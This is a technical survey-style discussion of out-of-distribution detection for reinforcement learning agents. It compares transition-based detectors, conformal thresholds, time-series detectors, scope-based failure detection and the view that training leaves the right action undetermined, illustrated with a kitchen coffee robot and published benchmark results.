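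Prashant and colleagues' category is also wider than its name suggests, because it includes states where outcomes are so random that the choice of action hardly matters, even if an agent has visited them thousands of times. Their formal condition flags a transition to s₂ if the probability that s₂ differs from the expected next state exceeds a threshold δ. Taken literally, this would flag nearly every transition in a continuous environment, because a random outcome almost never equals its average exactly. The condition also needs a measure of how large a difference counts, which their detector supplies.

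### A transition-based detector step by step

The designer first runs the trained policy in the training environment and records each state, action and next state. Haider and colleagues recorded 50 episodes, used 90% of the data to fit a model and held back the rest.

The model predicts a distribution over next states. For each number in the state, such as the angle of a joint, a network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimises the surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigned to what happened:

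surprise = (s′ − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ + constant

Suppose the network predicts that a command will raise the coffee robot's forearm by 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the arm rises by 10.5 degrees, the first term is 0.5. If a weak motor raises it by only 7 degrees, the first term is 18. The state of the arm may be ordinary in both cases, since the arm passed through 7 degrees many times in training, but stopping there after that command is unusual.

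Haider and colleagues fit five such networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and replace the surprise with a more robust score. At every step they draw 200 possible next states from each network and measure the distance from each of the 1,000 predictions to the actual next state. The score is the smallest of these distances, so one close prediction is enough for a transition to count as ordinary. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this score reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.84 for the surprise. The surprise is less robust because small errors can make even an ordinary transition look extremely improbable when the state contains many numbers. Disagreement among the predictions did worse still, since the networks often made the same confident mistake.

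Finally, the designer scores the held-back transitions, which contain no anomalies, and sets the threshold at or near the highest score.

### What ensembles of dynamics models can detect

Haider and colleagues tested the detector on CartPole, HalfCheetah and two simulated robot arms. Partway through each episode they changed the mass of the body, altered the actions before they took effect, or pushed on part of the robot. For severe disturbances, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96.

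CartPole provides the best evidence for the view. The policy was so robust that severe disturbances lowered its reward by only 2%, and the pole stayed in positions familiar from training. A detector that measured the distance from each state to its nearest neighbours in the training data scored 0.49, no better than guessing. When Haider and colleagues added the actions to its data, its score rose to 0.65, and the ensemble of dynamics models scored 0.96, because the evidence of the fault was in the relation between actions and results.

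None of the detectors could reliably detect disturbances of about 1%. The ensemble's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58. The policy's reward fell by at most 1%, so Haider and colleagues regard these misses as tolerable. Several density-based detectors did much worse than guessing, and the simplest had an AUROC of 0.27 on CartPole. Episodes begin with a brief phase in which the robot moves to a stable position, and the training data contain few such moments, so the density-based detectors gave the start of each ordinary episode a higher novelty score than the disturbance that came later.

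The ensemble also responded to changes that Haider and colleagues' definition excludes. It detected random sensor noise with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven environments of an existing benchmark, because noisy readings do not follow from the previous state in the usual way. Slow sensor drift was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole. A detector that has only the readings can't easily tell a faulty sensor from a changed environment, although the two are distinct in principle.

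Setting a threshold was difficult because the better choice varied by environment. Haider and colleagues tested the largest and the average score in the held-back data as thresholds, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. The largest score worked better on CartPole (0.92 against 0.62), and the average worked better on HalfCheetah (0.83 against 0.60). HalfCheetah's episodes are longer, so its five held-back episodes contain 5,000 steps, compared with at most 1,000 in the other environments. The largest ordinary error tends to be higher when there are more steps, and using it as the threshold then makes the detector less sensitive.

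### An autoencoder with a conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a more principled way to choose a threshold. If n held-back scores and one new ordinary score are equally likely to fall in any order, the new score has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest. More generally, a threshold above 95% of the held-back scores gives false alarms on about 5% of ordinary steps, whatever the distribution of scores. The assumption that every order is equally likely is only approximately true for agents, because successive steps of an episode depend on each other.

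Prashant and colleagues combine this idea with a conditional variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses the next state into a short code and another reconstructs the state from that code. Both networks also take the current state as input. Reconstruction tends to be accurate for transitions that were common in training and poor for rare ones, so the detector covers unfamiliar states as well as changed rules. They train five autoencoders, sort the reconstruction errors from a set of ordinary steps, and raise an alarm only if all five errors for a new transition are above the threshold.

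Prashant and colleagues claim that the threshold guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The claim is stronger than the method supports, because the calibration uses only errors from the training environment. Their algorithm sets the threshold so that a fraction δ of ordinary errors fall below it. With δ = 0.05 and a single autoencoder, about 95% of ordinary transitions would trigger an alarm. At least 95% of unfamiliar transitions would too if their errors are no smaller than ordinary errors, but ordinary data cannot confirm this. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms but also weakens the guarantee, since by the same reasoning detection could fall to 75%. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

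Their measured results do not depend on the guarantee, because the AUROC covers all thresholds. With altered physics or randomly disturbed actions, the autoencoders scored 0.762 on a simulated lunar lander and between 0.733 and 0.814 in three other environments. They outscored Haider and colleagues' ensemble in all four, by about 17% on the lander and 2% on a four-legged robot. On rare states in an unchanged environment, they scored between 0.771 and 0.936. An older method based on the agent's uncertainty nearly matched them on the lander (0.850 against 0.852) and outscored them on a swinging pendulum (0.823 against 0.797), so modelling transitions helped less when only the state was unfamiliar.

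### False alarms over a whole episode

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to every step, so an ordinary episode of 200 steps would produce 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of an episode with no false alarms would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so a coffee robot that stopped at each alarm would almost never finish making a cup.

If the designer wants a false alarm in only 1% of episodes, the false-alarm rate per step has to be about 1 in 20,000. Estimating a threshold for that rate directly takes at least 20,000 ordinary steps, and Haider and colleagues held back between 750 and 5,000. A threshold this strict also misses mild faults. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is about 3.9 above the average, and a fault that raised every score by 0.5 would cross it only about once in 2,900 steps.

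Accumulating the evidence works better. Nasvytis and colleagues do this with a running total called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). In the same example, the fault adds 0.5 to the total per step, while the random fluctuations partly cancel. A threshold of about 40 would keep false alarms to roughly 1% of 200-step episodes, and with the fault present, the total would typically reach it after about 80 steps.

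However, calibration has to use the same procedure as deployment. In Nasvytis and colleagues' published pseudocode, the total can fall below zero during calibration but not during deployment, so ordinary episodes reach higher totals in deployment. In this example, that would raise the rate of false alarms from 1% to about 2% of episodes.

### Disturbances that are correlated in time

Adding up scores does not help if the scores miss the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that models of single transitions miss faults when each disturbance is slight and resembles the one before. Dust on a camera lens, for example, produces the same error in frame after frame.

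They tested this with noise of the form Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t, where ε_t is fresh randomness and φ determines how much of the previous noise carries over. They trained agents with uncorrelated noise (φ = 0), then made the noise correlated partway through each test episode, either from one step to the next or across every second step. In some tests the noise affected the observations, and in others it affected the state, which changes the transition function.

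The paper's own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten states together. For each number in the state, it computes many statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then passes these to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, with unusual points needing fewer. The final score is the average over all the numbers in the state.

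In the simplest test, where the observation was pure noise, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 for one-step correlation, compared with 0.51 for the ensemble of dynamics models. With running totals added, DEXTER raised an alarm after 20 steps on average, while the ensemble raised none before the episodes ended at step 200. DEXTER also did best in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with noisy states. It was weaker on a simulated robot arm, scoring between 0.51 and 0.70 with noisy states.

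The ranking reversed for the severe disturbances Haider and colleagues had used. On CartPole, the ensemble scored between 0.90 and 1.0, and DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using the two together.

DEXTER's results on minor disturbances call for more caution. On CartPole it scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on these, higher than on the severe disturbances. But Nasvytis and colleagues report whichever is larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a detector whose scores fall when a disturbance begins is rated as highly as one whose scores rise. The density detector that scored 0.27 in Haider and colleagues' test, because it wrongly flagged the start of the episode as novel, would have scored 0.73 under that rule. Both tests also compare earlier steps of an episode with later ones, so ordinary drift could explain part of DEXTER's success on minor disturbances.

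### Eight detectors and nine anomalies

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues control for such drift by comparing against fault-free runs. They fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary runs of a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, then scored 20 runs with each of nine anomalies. They edited five of the anomalies into recorded observations. They applied the other four during the run, because a fault in the engines changes where the craft goes and what the policy does next.

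Every anomaly began at step 166 of 500, so the longest possible delay before an alarm was 334 steps. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The false-alarm column shows the FPR95, while the delay is measured with each detector's threshold, set from ordinary runs.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
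| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine control stuck on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
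| Movements magnified | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements magnified after one action only | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Movements magnified gradually | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

The dynamics ensemble, which follows Haider and colleagues' design, had the highest average AUROC at 0.874. It did best on all three anomalies that magnified the craft's movements, as expected under the rule-based view. But its alarms came very late or not at all, because its threshold was the largest score from held-out ordinary runs. Many scores from anomalous runs were higher than those of a fault-free run at the same step but still below that threshold.

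The detector based on time-series features, which summarises a moving window of readings, had an average AUROC of 0.839 and was usually much faster. It raised an alarm about 27 steps after the movements became larger, with an AUROC of 0.899. It was close to guessing on delayed readings (0.533), where each reading is one the craft could normally produce but arrives late.

Kernel density estimation, which scores a reading by how sparse the training data are around it, averaged 0.730. It did well when an anomaly moved the readings away from the training data. This happened with the stuck engine control. The fault was in how the craft responded to commands, but repeating the wrong action soon took the craft to unfamiliar positions. A detector built on the first view can therefore detect a change in the rules, but only after the change has affected where the agent goes.

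Neither disagreement among an ensemble's predictions (0.720) nor an autoencoder's reconstruction error (0.705) was the best detector for any anomaly. The distance from the average training reading, scaled by the usual spread, caught the sudden shift (0.981) and the stuck control (0.889) but averaged only 0.649. The detector that fell almost to chance after the correction for drift measures how quickly similar trajectories separate. CUSUM averaged 0.495 and was not the best even on the gradual change, which should have suited it. Accumulating a quantity over time, as CUSUM does, therefore helps only if that quantity is itself useful for detection.

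The size of the change mattered greatly. The dynamics ensemble scored 0.927 when Mittag and colleagues multiplied each movement by 2.2, but only 0.608 when they multiplied it by 1.15. All these results come from one policy in one simulated environment, so the detectors could rank differently elsewhere.

### Changes that the policy never touches

Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) object in *GalilAI* that an agent learns about its environment only through its own actions, so it can miss a change if its policy never explores the part that changed. The objection applies to any detector that only observes the policy's runs. If two transition functions agree on every state-action pair the policy reaches, they produce the same runs with the same probability, so the detector cannot tell the functions apart.

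Passive detection can miss such a change until the agent needs the part that has changed. If the coffee robot uses one motor only to catch a falling cup, that motor can fail weeks before any transition reveals it. A defender of passive detection can reply that the change does no harm until then, since the agent's behaviour and results are the same as before, but the robot will still fail to catch the cup when one falls.

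Even a visible change can have more than one explanation. Sontakke and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds and then loses an engine. The agent might mistake the aircraft's odd motion for the effect of a strong crosswind and increase fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might turn the aircraft's nose from side to side and conclude from the poor response that an engine had failed. Similarly, a robot may be unable to lift a cube because the cube is heavier or because an actuator is broken, and its training covered only the heavier cube.

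GalilAI, the method that they propose, performs experiments of this kind. The agent trains in environments that vary in some factors, such as the mass of a cube, and not in others, such as the health of the actuator. In a new environment it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates which training environments the new one most resembles. After failing to lift a cube, for example, it selects those with heavy cubes.
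2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the selected environments and the new one into two clearly separate groups according to what happens.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the method concludes that a factor that was constant in training has changed.

If the cube is merely heavy, it behaves like the other heavy cubes under any sequence of actions, but if the actuator is broken, some sequence should reveal the difference.

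Sontakke and colleagues tested the method on a three-fingered robot and three simulated walking or running bodies, with ten repetitions for each setting. On the robot, they report no false alarms, and the method detected every change in the rate at which the robot received observations. Small changes were harder to detect. The method performed poorly on two of the simulated bodies when their mass was 0.8 or 1.2 times the usual value, and it had limited success when gravity was close to its normal strength. The experiments it found were often easy to interpret. For example, a body learned to act as a sail to detect wind, and to fall freely to measure gravity independently of its mass.

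Active experiments have drawbacks that passive monitoring avoids. The search compares the same actions in the new environment and in the selected training environments, so the designer must keep the training environments available, usually as simulations. The experiments also take place before anyone knows what is wrong, and a fall that is harmless in simulation could wreck a real robot.

### The four kitchen cases under changed rules

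Under this view, repainting the walls leaves the situation inside, because paint doesn't change what the robot's commands do. Whether a practical detector classifies it that way depends on what the detector predicts. The paint would not affect a detector that predicts joint angles and the cup's position, but one that predicts the next camera image might make large errors because it never trained on walls of that colour.

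The unvisited corner is also inside under the strict version of the view, and Boult and colleagues' measure for CartPole would give it zero dissimilarity. But Prashant and colleagues would call it state-based OOD execution.

The weakened motor is the clearest case of "outside", and the first view did not cover it. A transition-based detector can catch the fault as soon as the arm moves less than predicted, possibly before the robot drops a cup. How soon this happens depends on the size of the fault, and the lunar lander results suggest that a loss of a few per cent could go unnoticed for a long time. The detector could not find a fault in a motor that the robot was not using, unless the robot tested that motor with a deliberate movement.

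The vase is harder to classify. The laws of motion are the same as before, but an arm that used to pass freely through that space will now hit something. Haider and colleagues count new kinds of object among the changes that can shift a transition function, so their definition probably places the vase outside. However, a detector of surprising transitions might flag nothing until the arm hit the vase. Even a perfect prediction of the collision would not settle whether the robot should avoid it, because the transition function doesn't describe whether people care about the vase.

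## The view that a situation is outside when the agent cannot handle it

Yang and colleagues define OOD detection mainly by new classes, but their survey also offers a definition based on generalisation, in which a detector should flag samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Designers decide what a model is not meant to do, and the survey's strict rule for game-playing agents is one such decision. But whether a model can generalise is a fact about the model, and it suggests a different boundary, where a situation is outside when the agent would fail in it.

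The main argument for this view is that novelty does no harm by itself. The CartPole policy, for example, lost almost no reward under severe disturbances. Definitions of "outside" based on the data or the rules leave open which differences matter, whereas under this one a difference matters if it makes the agent fail. The boundary lies where generalisation stops, and an ideal detector would interrupt the coffee robot only when it was about to fail.

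### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give this boundary a formal definition for classifiers. If Ω(x) is the correct output for an input x and f(x) is the network's output, the scope of the network is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a substitute for this task, which researchers adopted because they believed a network can handle whatever its training set contains. They describe two ways the substitute fails.

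A network can handle some novel inputs. One network classified 93.7% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. It still classified 80.4% correctly when the photographs were brightened by a factor of two, 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at a factor of four. The photographs do not clearly leave the training distribution at any point in this series. A monitor that rejected everything at a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

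The same network fails on some familiar inputs. It misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. A novelty test should not flag those images, since they are in the training data.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations, of which 200 are novel. It fails in 50 of the novel situations and in 40 of the familiar ones.

| | Agent copes | Agent fails | Total |
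|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Familiar | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 novel situations and nothing else. It catches 50 of the 90 failures, and three in four of its alarms are needless. Novelty is still useful evidence, because the agent fails in 25% of novel situations and only 5% of familiar ones. Flagging 200 situations at random would catch only about 18 failures. But the 40 missed failures occur in familiar situations, so better novelty detection can't catch them.

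Guérin and colleagues measured how large this problem is. They used three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with small alterations designed to fool the network. They tested two network designs on each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

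The network is always wrong on new classes, so every alarm there was justified. But the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those scenarios. It missed more on the other two kinds of unfamiliar image, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the experimenter includes. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 images of new classes, it catches 1,000 of 1,630, or 61%. A novelty detector can therefore miss a much larger share of failures when novelty is rare than it does on a balanced benchmark.

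Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by novelty detection gave a different order from ranking them by error detection. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the novelty ranking. Leaving out misclassified training images when drawing the boxes made the boxes tighter and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but it follows from defining scope by what the network can handle, since the network fails on those images even though they are familiar.

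In a larger comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) also judged detectors by the classifier's mistakes. They distinguish an "outlier label", which records whether an input comes from a different distribution, from a "failure label", which records whether the classifier is wrong. They argue that most work on OOD detection has the stated aim of catching failures but tests only for outliers. When they scored methods from several research fields on how well they detected failures under many kinds of distribution shift, the simple softmax baseline did best overall.

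### From correct answers to returns

An agent's actions do not have a correct answer in the way that a photograph has a label. The coffee robot can reach for the cup slightly too far to the left, correct itself and lose nothing. It can also make a sensible-looking turn that leaves it stuck ten seconds later. Whether the robot can handle a state therefore depends on everything that follows when its own policy continues from there. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the value of a state:

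V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in s and following the agent's policy

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The natural counterpart of model scope is the set of states whose value is at least some acceptable level c:

Scope = { s : V(s) ≥ c }

The expectation has to refer to the environment the agent is in now. If one of the robot's motors weakens, the same state can have a lower value than before.

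The designer has to choose c. If c is a fixed level of return, a kitchen without water is outside, because the robot can't make coffee there. If the designer instead compares the robot's return with the best any policy could achieve, as Boult and colleagues do with regret, the same kitchen is inside, because no other policy would do better. The fixed level is probably better for a detector that calls for help, because a person can refill the tank.

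### Harmless and dangerous novelty on a robot arm

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how well novelty detectors identify the situations an agent cannot handle safely. They first distinguished three reasons a situation can be unknown to an agent: the environment has changed since training, the agent explored too little of it, or the agent learned too little from what it encountered, for example because its network was too small. In the last case, a situation can still be unknown to an agent that has encountered it many times.

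They then list competing definitions. The most conservative, like the strict rule for game-playing agents, treats every state, transition or episode absent from training as unknown, which allows strict guarantees. The others treat a situation as known if it is similar enough to training, and differ in what they compare:

- individual states, by their distance from one another;
- whole trajectories;
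- the decision process that produced the data;
- a context variable, such as the friction in a robot's joints;
- the meaning of the scene, for which Haider and colleagues know of no general measure;
- future reward, which is closest to the scope view;
- the task itself, since a robot that learned to pick up boxes may be asked to throw them.

The choice of definition matters because each one misses something. For example, if similarity is measured by simple distance, a trajectory with a familiar shape in a new place can count as less similar than a nearby one with an entirely different shape.

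The experiment used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. Haider and colleagues trained a policy, froze it, and recorded 100 ordinary episodes to fit three detectors. The first measured the distance from the current state to the nearest training state. The second used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict several steps ahead. The third was the ensemble of dynamics models from their 2023 paper. They then changed the environment in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

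The detectors did well by the usual standard, with an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90 at telling steps in the changed environments from ordinary steps. To find out whether the alarms would have prevented accidents, Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous episode from the same starting conditions and stopped the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping prevented the drop. An alarm counted as timely only if it came by that point, which was on average between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change to the environment.

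Episode counts are out of 100, and the last two columns give the range across the three detectors. Timely warnings are a share of all dangerous episodes, and false alarms are a share of episodes without a dangerous drop.

| Change | Task completed | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | Timely warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 83–98% | 98–100% |
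| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 10–43% | 40–56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 58–81% | 97–98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 67–92% | 52–86% |
| Box moving at a steady speed | 44 | 68 | 27 | 18–32% | 100% |

The ensemble had the best averages, with timely warnings in 65% of dangerous episodes and false alarms in 81% of the others. Part of the problem was the fallback, because stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops of the moving box. But if we count only preventable drops and pool the five changes, the published percentages still imply timely warnings for about 81% of drops and false alarms in about 75% of harmless episodes. An alarm was therefore a poor indicator of whether a drop was coming. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is overly sensitive and not very specific.

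Fewer of the false alarms look needless if failure at the task counts as well as danger. With the large box, 48 episodes had no dangerous drop, but the robot completed the task in at most 14 of them. In the other 34 or more, it failed without dropping the box dangerously, so an alarm was false only in the sense that nothing dangerous happened. With the heavy box, the robot completed the task in 82 episodes and dropped the box dangerously in 30, so it did both in at least 12. An agent's scope therefore depends on the measure of success.

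The results also show how poorly people can guess an agent's scope. The Fraunhofer article on stacking cubes predicted that a sphere would cause more trouble than a bigger cube, but on this robot arm the policy completed the task four times as often with the sphere as with the larger box. The tasks are not identical, but nobody could have known which object was harder for this policy without running it.

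### A detector that responds only to worse results

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, build this view into the detector. They score each run of a policy from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse performance. For example, a successful grasp scores 0 and a failed one scores 1. A new distribution of environments counts as out of distribution only if the policy's expected score there is higher than in training. Changes that don't raise the expected score don't count, however visible they are.

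Their method first bounds the policy's expected cost in the training distribution. They use PAC-Bayes theory, in which the designer fixes a probability distribution over policies before seeing the data, and training then produces an updated distribution. For a policy drawn from the updated distribution, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected training cost ≤ average cost on m training environments + √R

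R = [ D₂ + ln( 2√m / (δ/2)³ ) ] / 2m

D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies. The bound is tighter when D₂ is smaller and when there are more training environments.

After deployment, the robot runs in n new environments. If its average cost exceeds the bound by τ, the probability of a result at least this bad, supposing that expected cost has not risen, is at most exp(−2nτ²). Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs and report a bound of 0.1. Suppose that it then tries three bowls and fails each time. The average cost is 1, so τ is 0.9 and the probability is at most exp(−4.86), or about 0.8%. With two failures out of three, the limit is about 15%, which is not conclusive. In the experiments, both of their detectors recognised the change from mugs to bowls after four attempts in simulation and three on a real robot. (For the 500 mugs used in training,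 the formula gives a bound of at least 0.14, so the reported 0.1 presumably comes from a tighter calculation. Three failures out of three would be conclusive either way.)

A second version of the detector lets the designer limit how often it declares a harmless change out of distribution and how often it declares a harmful one safe. Prashant and colleagues could not guarantee their detection rate from ordinary data alone, but Farid and colleagues can support their limits because they use the robot's measured performance in the new environments. However, their detector can return "unknown", which counts as neither kind of error. A detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both guarantees, so the guarantees limit wrong verdicts but don't ensure that the detector notices a harmful change.

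In tests on a simulated drone, Farid and colleagues changed the arrangement of obstacles in a way that left the drone's expected cost almost the same. The cost-based detectors flagged only 0.1% of the test sets, each of which contained ten environments, while the softmax baseline flagged 100% and a related score flagged 98.6%. On a real drone, the cost-based detectors also detected a wind of about 5 metres per second, which was not visible in the depth images that the policy received. However, they flagged slight increases in cost less often than the two baselines did, and their results were inconclusive after ten real flights through narrower gaps.

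The definition applies to a distribution of environments rather than to a single situation. If a robot did better than before in nine kitchens but started a serious fire in the tenth, its average performance could still be better than in training.

### Success becomes visible too late

The most practical objection is that nobody can observe whether an agent succeeds until it has acted. Haider and colleagues note that the reward is usually unavailable after deployment. Farid and colleagues assume that a robot can measure its own costs, but even then it does so at the end of a run. A drone that detects danger by its rising cost has to fly too close to obstacles first, and may hit them.

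A defender can reply that a definition need not provide a test. The other views have the same gap, since designers cannot directly observe the support of a distribution or the transition function and have to estimate them from data. Failure can also be estimated in advance. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), a predictor monitors a robot during a run and stops it if failure seems likely. The method bounds the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and these bounds closely matched the rates measured in 20,000 held-out simulated environments. In hardware trials, a drone using the predictor never crashed because of a missed failure, although there were only 15 trials in each setting. Researchers now also build failure detectors for robots that run on large pretrained models.

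This reply works only as far as the failure predictor generalises. The predictor learns from failures in known environments, and limits calculated from a sample of environments apply only to others from the same source. In a kitchen unlike those it learned from, the predictor may be as wrong as the policy. The designer therefore still has a reason to check for novelty, because it is a sign that the predictor is no longer reliable.

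### Retraining changes the scope

The scope and the ideal monitor change with the network, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, because two networks with different weights usually make different mistakes. A developer who updates the coffee robot's policy every month would have to measure its scope again each time, even though the training images from the original kitchen had not changed. Detectors also become harder to compare. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some detection methods alter the classifier they monitor, and that a method that makes the classifier worse can appear to be a better detector if the extra errors are easy to spot.

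They propose judging the classifier and the detector together by the error rate among the inputs that the detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. An extra error that is easy to detect then no longer improves the score, because the average includes the loose thresholds at which the detector accepts it.

The change of scope is arguably a strength of the view. Suppose the agent in the 1,000-situation example improves until it fails in only 10 of the 200 novel situations. A perfect novelty detector would still raise 200 alarms, and 190 of them would now be needless. A detector of failures should raise fewer alarms as the agent improves, so its boundary must move with the agent. The drawback is that the agent must be tested repeatedly, which means running it, sometimes until it fails.

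### Whether this is still detection of the unfamiliar

A critic can also object that the view merges failures in new situations with failures in familiar ones. The 40 failures in familiar situations have nothing to do with distributions, and it is odd to call them "outside" the training experience when the agent has met such situations many times. The distinction also matters for repairs. If the agent fails because a situation is new, the developer should collect data there. More data of the same kind may not fix a failure in a familiar situation, because the problem may be a network that is too small or a task that depends partly on luck.

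Some defenders openly accept the change of meaning. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) redefines "in-distribution" to mean the images on which the model's prediction meets human expectations, rather than the whole training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues restrict the claim to systems with a defined task. They agree that novelty is the right thing to detect when there is no task, as in a search for oddities in unlabelled data.

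Another response is to keep both questions. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) defines the best strategy for accepting or rejecting inputs when some are foreign, and contrasts it with methods that output a single uncertainty score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each input one score for familiarity and another for confidence in the predicted label. Their system accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds, and they judge it by whether it accepts correct predictions and rejects everything else. The familiarity score helped a lot when the foreign images differed greatly from the training images, but only slightly when they were similar.

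Their comparison somewhat favours two scores. They choose the best pair of thresholds using the test data, including the foreign images, so two scores can never do worse than one, because the system can ignore the second. A developer who doesn't know what the foreign inputs will look like can't choose thresholds this way. Still, using two scores addresses the critic's point about repairs, because the developer can see which score led to a rejection.

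### The four kitchen cases by their results

Under this view, the classification of the four cases depends on what the robot does in the kitchen, so nobody can classify them by inspecting the kitchen or comparing it with the training data.

The repainted walls count as inside if the robot still makes coffee. They could easily be outside, since Kirk and colleagues found that policies trained in a single environment are fragile. The same walls could be inside for one robot and outside for another trained on the same images, if the first had learned to find the machine by its shape and the second by the colour of the wall behind it.

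On this view, the unvisited corner is inside the distribution if the robot can find its way from there to the machine, and outside if it drives in circles, even though the rules have not changed.

Whether the weakened motor puts the robot outside its scope depends on how much strength the motor has lost. A loss of a few per cent changes the transition function but may not make the robot spill any coffee, so the situation can still be within scope. It is outside once the robot drops cups more often than its owner will accept.

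Whether the kitchen with the vase is outside depends on how the designer measures success. A robot that knocks over the vase and then makes coffee gets the full return if only the coffee counts, so the situation is inside, but it is outside if breaking the vase counts as a failure. The training reward can't be used to choose between these measures, because the training kitchen never had a vase.

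## The view that a situation is outside when training leaves the right action undetermined

On the fourth view, a situation is outside when hypotheses that fit the training experience imply different actions. The coffee robot trained in a kitchen without a vase, where making coffee and making coffee without breaking anything required the same movements. Its training experience therefore fits both goals equally well. When a vase stands between the robot and the machine, the first goal calls for pushing past it and the second does not.

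The argument for this view begins with the many policies and goals that fit the same training experience. Where they all lead to the same action, the agent doesn't need to know which is right, but where they differ, even a very capable agent can only guess. In the video game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" fit the training equally well. Neither more levels of the same kind nor a more skilful policy would distinguish the two goals.

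### The hypotheses that fit the training experience

Let a hypothesis M be a complete decision process, with its own transition function and reward function, and let D be the training experience. The set of consistent hypotheses is

C(D) = { M : M agrees with every transition and reward in D }

If outcomes are random, M agrees with D when it gives D a non-zero probability. A situation s is inside if some action is best in s under every M in C(D), and outside otherwise. The hypotheses can differ in any other way. The robot doesn't need to know what the cup is made of if the same grip is best for every possible material.

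Taken literally, this definition puts almost every new situation outside. Under one hypothesis, coffee is worthless in rooms with blue walls, and that hypothesis fits the record of a white kitchen perfectly. The usual remedy is to weight the hypotheses. The designer chooses a prior P(M), which gives the probability of each hypothesis before training, and Bayes' rule updates it:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) P(M) / P(D)

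The result is called the posterior. The blue-wall hypothesis is still consistent with the data, but a sensible prior gives it almost no weight. The drawback is that the boundary now depends on the prior, so two designers who agree on every fact about the training data can still classify the same kitchen differently.

An undetermined action is also different from a failure. In the kitchen without water, the agent can't complete its task, but giving up is the right action under every hypothesis.

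### How a fully observed environment becomes partly observed

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses the posterior to explain why policies generalise poorly. In an ordinary decision process, the agent observes the full state, which contains everything it needs to choose well. But after limited training, the agent doesn't know which decision process it is in. The missing information is about the environment as a whole, and no single observation supplies it.

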